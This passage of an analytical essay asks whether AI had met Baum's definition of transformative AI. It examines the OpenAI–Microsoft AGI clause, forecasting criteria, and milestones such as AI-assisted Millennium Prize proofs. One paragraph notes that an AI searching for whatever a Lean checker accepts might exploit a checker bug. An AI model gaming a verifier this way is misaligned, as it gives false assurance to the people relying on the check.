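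Counting potential effects avoids this but can include far too much. The first transistor had the potential to transform the world, given decades of further inventions. A reasonable compromise would count the effects a system would have if people used it as widely as they could without any further research breakthrough. This borrows from Baum's definition of near-term AI, which covers straightforward applications of existing techniques. The unused surveillance program would then qualify if its use would transform society, while a laboratory prototype that still needed a breakthrough would not. This reading also strengthens Baum's objection, because more of the systems of 2020 could meet the definition if their potential effects counted than if only their actual effects did.

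### AlphaFold under different readings

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2018 the first version ranked first in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. The second version did far better in the next contest, with results announced in November 2020, and for many proteins its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

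The table applies the five choices to the second version.

| Condition and choice | AlphaFold qualifies if ... | It fails, or is doubtful, if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone: how much | success on a problem that occupied one science for decades is enough | the achievement must matter to every science |
| Milestone: which scale | the test is accurate prediction | the test is explaining how a protein folds, step by step |
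| Milestone: compared with what | the comparison is with earlier prediction programs | the comparison is with everything a human biologist can do |
| Milestone: what is judged | the program and the experimental data behind it count together | the program must succeed without decades of human results to learn from |
| Effects: how much | transforming one field is enough | most of life must change |
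| Effects: which scale | the measure is how biologists work | the measure is national income |
| Effects: compared with what | the comparison is with structural biology before 2020 | the comparison is with the industrial revolution |
| Effects: actual or potential | medicines that it might help researchers to find count | only measured changes outside the laboratory count |
| Effects: what is judged | AI as a whole counts | AlphaFold must have the effects by itself |

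Some of these readings are fairer than others. Comparing AlphaFold with everything a biologist can do would turn the milestone condition into something close to a test of human-level intelligence, which would defeat much of the purpose of a catch-all definition. Requiring success without human data also seems too strict, since human scientists learn from earlier results too. The strict readings of the effects condition are easier to defend, because people ordinarily look at more than one science when they judge whether a technology has transformed society.

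Judging AI as a whole creates a different problem because it doesn't let Baum distinguish one system from another. If the combined effects of AI are large enough, every system in the field qualifies, including both AlphaFold and a spam filter. This reading could still help to show that AI has transformed society. A group of related systems is a better unit for Baum's job-loss example, since many programs might displace workers together even if none would do so alone.

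AlphaFold also shows why the date matters. Baum's paper came out six months before the results for the second version, so only the first version could support his claim about current AI. The first version beat its competitors, but its predictions were often much less accurate than experiments. So the AlphaFold of May 2020 is much less certain to have met the milestone condition than the version in the table.

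### Whether vagueness is enough to reject a definition

Baum tolerates vague words in his definition of near-term AI, and later in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* he uses the vagueness of one of them, "clear". He writes that as the path to building a system becomes less clear, the system gradually passes from near-term to medium-term, and presentists may gradually lose interest in it. A sharp boundary would represent these gradual changes badly.

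A precise definition can still be useless for picking out future AI. "AI that can beat the world chess champion" is fairly precise, but IBM's Deep Blue met that definition in 1997. The vague term "human-level" still excluded every existing system in 2020 on any acceptable reading. A vague term can work well when the cases people need to classify are far from its boundary, which is why Chen and colleagues are willing to rely on paradigm cases of general intelligence.

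The more serious complaint is that the catch-all definition may fail to exclude current systems. A defender could stipulate stricter readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we judge such stipulations by how simple and fruitful they are and how much ordinary usage they preserve. A stipulation preserves more ordinary usage if it draws the line through borderline cases rather than clear ones.

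A reading that excluded the systems of 2020 would have been useful for Baum's purpose. Whether it would also have fit ordinary usage depends on cases such as AlphaGo's victory over the world's best Go players. If that victory was clearly a major intellectual milestone, a reading that denies this gives the words a different meaning. If it was a borderline case, Baum could have kept the definition and set a stricter threshold for what counts as major.

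Leaving such cases undecided would have done little harm, because a reader who is unsure whether to call AlphaGo long-term AI can still follow an argument about the medium term. Vagueness does more harm when people have to act on the classification and stand to gain or lose by it.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made both revenue payments and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depend on whether AGI existed. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it received access only to what OpenAI called "pre-AGI" technology. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI much as OpenAI does in public, as a "highly autonomous system" that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

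Nearly every part of this wording can be read in several ways. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each occupation. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the wages people earn from them, and a system might pass one test and fail the other. "Highly autonomous" has no threshold. The contract changed several times, but the companies never published a more precise version of this definition.

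| Date | Standard for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| 2023 (reported) | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | OpenAI | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition, not given in the announcement | OpenAI declares, an independent panel verifies | Revenue payments, some exclusive rights and access to research methods |
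| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

Musk showed how easily someone could dispute the original standard when he claimed in 2024 that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he cited GPT-4's exam results, including a 90th-percentile score on the US bar exam. This was weak evidence, since few jobs consist of taking exams, but the contract contained no test that would have refuted his claim.

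The reported profit threshold replaces the vague phrase "most economically valuable work" with a number, but accounts of what it required differ. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that AGI required systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder, a news site about AI, summarises the same report as requiring systems to actually generate those returns and also to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

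Although the number was exact, the date of AGI was left open because the two accounts differ over whether the effects had to be actual or only potential. That difference could have been worth years of revenue. OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test based on actual profits was a long way from being met. A test based on ability could be met much sooner, perhaps with a sales forecast that Microsoft would have strong reason to challenge.

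Profit is also a poor measure of a system's general intelligence. A company with little competition could earn $100 billion from a mediocre model, while another might earn almost nothing from a brilliant one if rivals gave similar models away. The threshold still made some sense in a contract about investors' returns.

The companies had opposite interests in how to read the clause. A declaration of AGI would have released OpenAI from obligations and ended Microsoft's rights, and TechRadar notes that until October 2025, OpenAI could make that declaration alone. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) cites a Wired report that the definition had become a point of contention in negotiations and that the tension had spread to unpublished OpenAI research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had his own standard, world GDP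 growth of 10% a year, under which Microsoft would have kept its rights for a very long time. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists this standard among the definitions and cites an article about Nadella for it.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). A panel can give a binding answer in a borderline case even though the word remains vague, much as a court does when it decides whether a driver took "reasonable care". The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the standard they would apply.

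The companies also reduced what the panel's decision would affect. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But OpenAI's revenue payments would still have stopped once the panel verified AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts these payments at 20% of OpenAI's product revenue. For every $10 billion in annual sales, $2 billion therefore depended on how a few experts interpreted "most economically valuable work".

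The clause ended on April 27, 2026, before anyone had triggered it. The amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced fixed the payments through 2030 and capped their total. It also let Microsoft keep its licence through 2032, but made it non-exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel or any duty on OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

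After two attempts to make AGI easier to identify, the companies replaced it with dates. This worked because they needed to know when payments would stop, and a date specifies that better than a theory of intelligence could. Baum could not do the same, because a definition by date would leave out his subject, which is what AI can do or what it changes.

The end of the clause also made it much less risky to talk loosely about AGI. When Greg Brockman announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler reports, and pointed out that the term was no longer a contractual trigger. Microsoft's lawyers would have had to take such a remark seriously a year earlier.

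### Exact criteria on Metaculus

Forecasters have the same need for a clear verdict as the parties to a contract, and Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, tried to meet it with a list of tests. One of its questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists four things that the system must do:

- pass a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that it is the human;
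- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests knowledge of the world through questions such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

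A single system has to meet all four criteria. They settle several of the choices that Baum left open. They are based on capabilities, so nobody has to wait for effects, and they include three numerical thresholds. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence could still agree on whether a program had explored 24 rooms.

The definition is still vague about what counts as a "unified" system. Metaculus, as quoted by Matuschak, says the system must be "integrated enough" to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, but integration comes in degrees. A language model that hands the Atari game to a separate program it has written would be a borderline case.

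The requirement matters for judging claims of progress. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that says AI had reportedly met three of the four criteria by February 2026, with only the Atari game remaining. But the post credits the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd questions to GPT-3 and the SAT score to GPT-4, so it doesn't show that any single model met all three. GPT-4.5 might well have done so, since later models in a series can usually do what earlier ones did, but someone would have to check.

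The exact criteria are less closely connected to what people wanted to forecast. The designers of the Winograd challenge hoped that no program could succeed by using statistics from large collections of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better on the existing test set than anyone had expected. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed when people chose the test. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to definitions by test performance also applies, since a developer could train one model for just these four tasks.

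The criteria can also err in the other direction. An AI system that did the work of half the world's accountants but failed at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* would not meet Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI. The catch-all definition handles this case much better, because an effect of that size is large on any acceptable reading, and most people would call it transformative.

A market on another forecasting site, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, used looser wording. It would resolve to "yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One commenter declined to bet on those terms because they considered industry experts biased. Another explained their bet on "no" by citing the Atari game and the "unified system" requirement, which come from the Metaculus question and do not appear in this market's rule.

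## Have AI systems passed major intellectual milestones?

A check of Baum's milestone condition should start with goals published before any system had met them, such as Metaculus's criteria. These are better evidence than milestones picked afterwards, because almost any new ability can seem major to someone looking for a milestone.

People predict small milestones as well as major ones, and one list that researchers have used since 2016 includes folding laundry. A major milestone should therefore meet two requirements besides being predicted in advance. The task should be hard for able humans, so that most people who train for it still fall short. The result should also matter beyond the test, to someone with no interest in how capable machines are. A proof that other mathematicians can build on meets the second requirement, but a record quiz score does not.

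These tests give one reading of "major", and a critic could fairly adjust it. The advance-notice test only guards against hindsight, so a wholly unexpected discovery could fail it and still be major. The difficulty test excludes everything a child can do, though some of those tasks have been among the hardest for machines.

### Predictions from 1958 to 2023

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that one would write music critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true about 29 years after their deadline.

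In 2011 Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of 21 specialists at a 2009 conference on AGI. The survey covered four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and superhuman intelligence. The specialists disagreed strongly about when AI would reach these milestones, and even in what order.

The longest lists of milestones come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mostly repeats the questions asked in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers on 39 tasks. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year.

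Each respondent considered four tasks and gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to every respondent's answers, giving the probability that the task becomes feasible within *t* years. They then averaged the curves of the roughly 250 people who had considered that task:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + ... + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

The forecast is the value of *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches one half. Solving a famous open problem in mathematics had the latest forecast of the 39 tasks.

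| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2023 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

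These dates are rough. Respondents gave later dates when the researchers fixed the years and asked for probabilities than when they fixed the probabilities and asked for years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first wording gave 34 years and the second 17. Individual answers also varied widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives estimates from 18 respondents to the 2016 survey for an AI that performs well in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The median for an even chance was 35 years, and answers ranged from 5 to 1,000 years.

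The lists are still useful as a record of what specialists considered difficult before they knew the outcome. For that purpose, the order of the tasks matters more than the dates.

### The position in May 2020

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. This win clearly passes the first two tests, because Simon and Newell had named it as a milestone nearly four decades earlier and almost nobody who studies chess could have beaten Kasparov.

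Deep Blue does much worse on the third. It examined around 200 million positions a second, evaluating them with rules its engineers had tuned for chess. The program had no use outside the game, and its victory did not resolve any open question in chess or science.

AlphaGo has a better claim than Deep Blue. Go has far too many possible continuations for Deep Blue's method to work well. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Many specialists had expected a win over a top professional to take another decade. Professionals then studied AlphaGo's unusual moves and changed how they played. Its successor, AlphaZero, used a more general version of the method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The result therefore mattered somewhat beyond the match, mainly to Go players and AI researchers.

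A less famous case comes closer to fulfilling Simon and Newell's prediction about theorems. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that human mathematicians had tried and failed to solve since the 1930s. But the program did not discover the conjecture, and the result interested mostly specialists.

As of May 2020, AI had met the milestone condition under some reasonable readings of "major" but not others. Deep Blue counts if a milestone only has to be difficult and identified in advance, but not if the result has to matter widely outside AI, which probably rules out AlphaGo and EQP too. This supports Baum's statement that current systems "arguably" met the catch-all definition, if he had milestones in mind.

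It does not show that Baum had to give up the definition, because he could have taken "major" to mean a milestone like the four in his own 2011 survey, none of which AI systems had convincingly reached by 2020. The closest they came was in a 2014 contest, where a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded about a third of the judges that it was human. Few researchers accepted the result as a pass, and the chatbot had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

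### Imitation, olympiads and unfamiliar games

In 1950, Alan Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine could converse so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. By this standard, a machine passes his test if it deceives judges at least 30% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomised experiments with different groups of participants. A judge held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. A judge who could not tell them apart would choose the machine half the time.

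| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

GPT-4.5 did much better than Turing's standard requires. Judges had to decide whether it or a real person was the human, and they chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its conversations.

ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's words into questions, scored about as low as GPT-4o, a vastly more capable system. Judges in short conversations therefore seem to respond to manner of speaking as well as to intelligence. Jones and Bergen established that a machine can pass for a person under these conditions. That matters for fraud and other deception, but it is weak evidence of the general thinking ability that many people wanted the test to measure.

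Style is irrelevant in mathematical contests. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best school-age competitors have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, worth seven points each. In 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, for 35 points out of 42. That was the lowest score to earn gold, which about 11% of human contestants won. Researchers had already set an olympiad gold medal as a "grand challenge" for AI, so this milestone passes the first test as well as the second. It fails the third because contest problems have known answers, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out.

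ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) explains that its designers wanted to measure how well a system learns new skills and finds rules it has not seen before, using tasks that are easy for people and difficult for AI. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve.

When the ARC Prize foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, it scored the best AI model at about 0.5%. That September, it reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, obtained with different harnesses. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model can keep in view.

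| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with context-management features that OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

The Standard score is the fairer comparison between models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. The higher score, 99.9%, is better evidence of what people can do with the model, since they can use the helpful software too. The 37-point gap suggests that much of the model's remaining difficulty was keeping track of what it had already tried. Anyone who counts built-in tools as part of the system, as Burnell and colleagues do, has a reason to accept the higher score.

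Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not meet the requirement of difficulty for humans, because the designers chose tasks that people find easy. This is a weakness in the requirement, since someone who cares about progress towards general intelligence might consider ARC-AGI-3 a more important milestone than any contest medal because it tests something that people do without effort and machines had been unable to do. Research is more relevant to the question of whether AI has achieved anything intellectually remarkable.

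### The Navier–Stokes problem

Mathematicians published a suitable list of research goals long before any AI could attempt them. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) describes the choice as focusing on "important classic questions that have resisted solution over the years", which covers both importance and difficulty.

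One of the problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to predict how air and water flow. With the fluid's density set to one, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0

where **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and **f** any force from outside. The second equation prevents the fluid from being compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is a *singularity*, in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth the flow out, so it is far from obvious that this can happen.

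On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its AI agents had found a Navier–Stokes singularity. It used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began.

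Their solution is a vortex that gets thinner and faster, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this force as central to the claim. Anyone can write down a flow **u** that speeds up to infinity and then rearrange the equation to find the force **f** that would produce it. That force is usually infinite too, so this proves nothing. OpenAI says the agents found a flow in which the huge terms cancel and leave a force that stays smooth. This is a real achievement, but easier than finding a singularity with no outside force.

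The official problem has four versions, labeled A to D, and a proof of any one settles it. OpenAI says it proved C and D, which allow a force. OpenAI decided not to claim the $1 million prize, and The Next Web infers that the company has doubts about meeting the formal criteria. That inference is weak. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers estimated that running the agents cost millions of dollars, so the prize would have been a small reward for prolonging a dispute over credit.

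That dispute does affect how much credit AI deserves. The company started its effort after hearing rumours about the work of two human mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. The agents therefore worked on a problem that people were close to solving, and humans actively directed them. But nobody had solved it, and only three years earlier, Grace and colleagues' respondents had estimated that this kind of success was 27 years away.

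### What a computer check establishes

OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step, which took 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says that the check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, and that the proof would be the most important by an AI up to that point if it survives further scrutiny. NPR also found that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct.

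A Lean check can mislead if the theorem at the top of the file differs subtly from the problem people care about, or if Lean itself has a fault. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to get a tiny false proof of the theorem past the checker. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An honest attempt at a proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI that searches for anything the checker will accept might exploit one.

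A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, was checked more thoroughly. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the usual estimate. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

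The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Volunteers addressed both dangers:

- They used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which specialists had examined before the proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code for themselves and got the same output.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly.
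- Several independent programs checked the logic. Two of these come with their own formal proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

This is about the strongest evidence a proof can have when no person has followed all of it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's argument also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, but the certificate applies only to the classical version.

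The case is weaker on how much of the proof is Claude's work. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he admits he is not yet an expert in those parts. A human mathematician who contributed as much would certainly be a co-author. But if the milestone condition requires an AI to succeed alone, OpenAI's agents are a better example, even though the case for their result's importance is narrower.

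On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge published a 79-page paper with Buckmaster that claims a Navier–Stokes singularity without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that nobody outside their team had checked the paper and that a numerical certificate it depends on was still unreleased. If the result holds, it would remove the objection about forcing, but it adds little to the case until others confirm it.

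### The 722 manuscripts

Two famous proofs could still be exceptions, and the size of OpenAI's October 6, 2026 release bears on that question. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a resolution of the free group factor problem, which has been open since the 1940s.

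The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements and citations. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have checked them all in a day.

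Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156. Lean cannot show that a result is new or interesting. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half were released without full verification. International Business Times notes that the independent mathematicians who advised on the release have not endorsed the findings.

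One of the claims, from an OpenAI manuscript, is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies this weaker statement, because under the hypothesis every zero has real part at most 1/2. Mathematicians can now accept the statement as true without knowing whether the manuscript's argument is sound.

The release is therefore good evidence that AI can produce research mathematics in many fields, though it gives little reason to trust any particular unchecked result. Even if most of the unformalised proofs failed, the remaining proofs would make it hard to call the two Millennium results isolated successes.

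### The cases against the three tests

| Case | Named in advance | Hard for able humans | Matters beyond the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | Yes, in 1958 | Yes | Very little |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (2016) | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, for Go players and AI methods |
| GPT-4.5 passes a five-minute Turing test (2025) | Yes, in 1950 | No | Somewhat, because it makes deception easier |
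| Olympiad gold standard (2025) | Yes | Yes | Very little, since the answers were known |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Yes | No, by design | Not yet clear |
| Navier–Stokes singularity with a force (2026) | Yes, in 2000 | Yes | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, with Claude (2026) | Yes, in 1859 and 2000 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (2026) | Some of the problems | Many probably are | Depends on which proofs hold |

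Only the two Millennium problems pass all three tests, and both solutions date from late 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is the more clearly important of the two, because many published theorems assume it is true. A proof establishes those theorems too, whether a person or an AI system found it.

Some mathematicians would say that the table leaves out what they value most, which is human understanding. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166 pages. He was excited by the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times. If an intellectual milestone has to increase human understanding, neither proof was clearly one when it appeared.

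This view is too strict as a reading of "major intellectual milestone", though it is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for. If a reclusive human genius had published a correct but almost unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people would have called it a milestone and dated the achievement from the proof, even if readers had needed years to learn from it. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the announcement one "of historic significance", although he said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the money.

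As of late 2026, it is therefore much harder than it was in 2020 to deny that AI systems have met the milestone condition. The catch-all definition does not require autonomy, though a critic can still insist that AI must choose its own problems and work without human direction.

### The AI effect

People have often stopped counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it, a tendency called the *AI effect*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with its best-known summary, that AI is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. After Deep Blue, many people described chess as mere calculation.

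If that change of mind came only from reluctance to give machines credit, Baum's claim about the systems of 2020 is stronger than it looks, because Deep Blue had passed a major milestone by the standards of the people who proposed that milestone. But the change could also have been a sensible response to new information. In 1958, chess skill was evidence of general reasoning because every known strong player could reason generally. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play strong chess without general reasoning, by using fast search and a good evaluation rule.

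A calculation makes the difference clearer. Let *A* be the ability that a milestone should reveal and *M* the event that a system reaches the milestone. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a successful system has the ability is

P(*A* | *M*) = P(*M* | *A*)P(*A*) / [P(*M* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*M* | not *A*)P(not *A*)]

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having general reasoning before anyone sees it play chess, and that it would win 90% of the time if it did. If a system without general reasoning would win only 5% of the time, a victory raises the probability from 10% to 67%. If such a system turns out to win 60% of the time, the same victory raises the probability only to 14%. This example, with invented numbers, shows how a milestone can lose most of its value as evidence even if nobody is prejudiced against machines.

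Critics are justified in lowering a milestone's standing when they can point to a way of reaching it without the ability in question. They could do this for chess, and ELIZA's 23% is partial evidence of the same problem with the Turing test. Lowering a milestone's standing is probably bias when nothing has changed except that a machine succeeded, or when the critics' standard would also disqualify people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection to proofs that recombine known techniques risks setting such a standard.

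A claim can also be rejected because the event never happened. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers. The claim was corrected by Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems and marks one as open if he does not know of a solution. His correction had nothing to do with the AI effect, and it is no reason to dismiss the proofs of 2026, which depend on separate evidence.

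Those proofs are less likely to be downgraded later than chess was. A chess victory was valuable mainly for what it seemed to reveal about the machine, so discovering how the machine won took away much of that value. If researchers found that Claude had reached its part of the Riemann proof by a huge and unimaginative search, they might think less of its mathematical insight, but the theorem and everything mathematicians had built on it would still hold. Baum's condition requires only that an AI achieve a major milestone, whether or not it thinks as a mathematician would.

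## Have AI systems had large and transformative effects?

Judging Baum's effects condition requires comparing the world as it is with the world as it would have been without the AI. Figures on use and spending are much easier to find, but they can't replace that comparison. A billion people could use a chatbot mainly for questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine, and a company can spend heavily on software without increasing its output.

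### The position in May 2020

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and products a person sees, were probably the AI that most people encountered most often in 2020. YouTube said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. But this figure measures use, and doesn't show what people would have watched, believed or bought if YouTube had ordered its videos differently.

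Andrew Guess and colleagues came closer to an answer with an experiment around the 2020 US election. Working with Meta, they moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment could not measure how a decade of ranking had affected society as a whole, for instance by changing what newspapers chose to publish.

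AI surveillance had more severe effects on the people it reached. In Xinjiang, in western China, police combined checkpoints, face-recognition cameras and a data platform that flagged people for investigation. According to official documents leaked in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent over 15,000 of them to internment camps. It is uncertain how much AI contributed. The platform depended heavily on files police had compiled by hand, and it may have sorted people by fairly simple rules. If the authorities would have detained as many people anyway, AI had only a small effect, even though this use of it was terrible. If AI let them do in months what would otherwise have taken many years, it changed the power of a state over millions of people, which meets Allan Dafoe's definition of transformative AI.

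It is less clear that either technology met the lowest level in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, which requires practically irreversible change in at least one domain. Meta switched off its ranking for the people in the experiment without much trouble, and a government could take down its cameras. But a government that relies on its cameras has little reason to remove them, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow for change that lasts because a technology has altered incentives.

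The economy showed no sign of a transformation. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, below its long-run average. So as of May 2020, AI had met the effects condition only if severe effects in one place or modest effects on a great many people are enough to meet it.

### Use and spending since 2020

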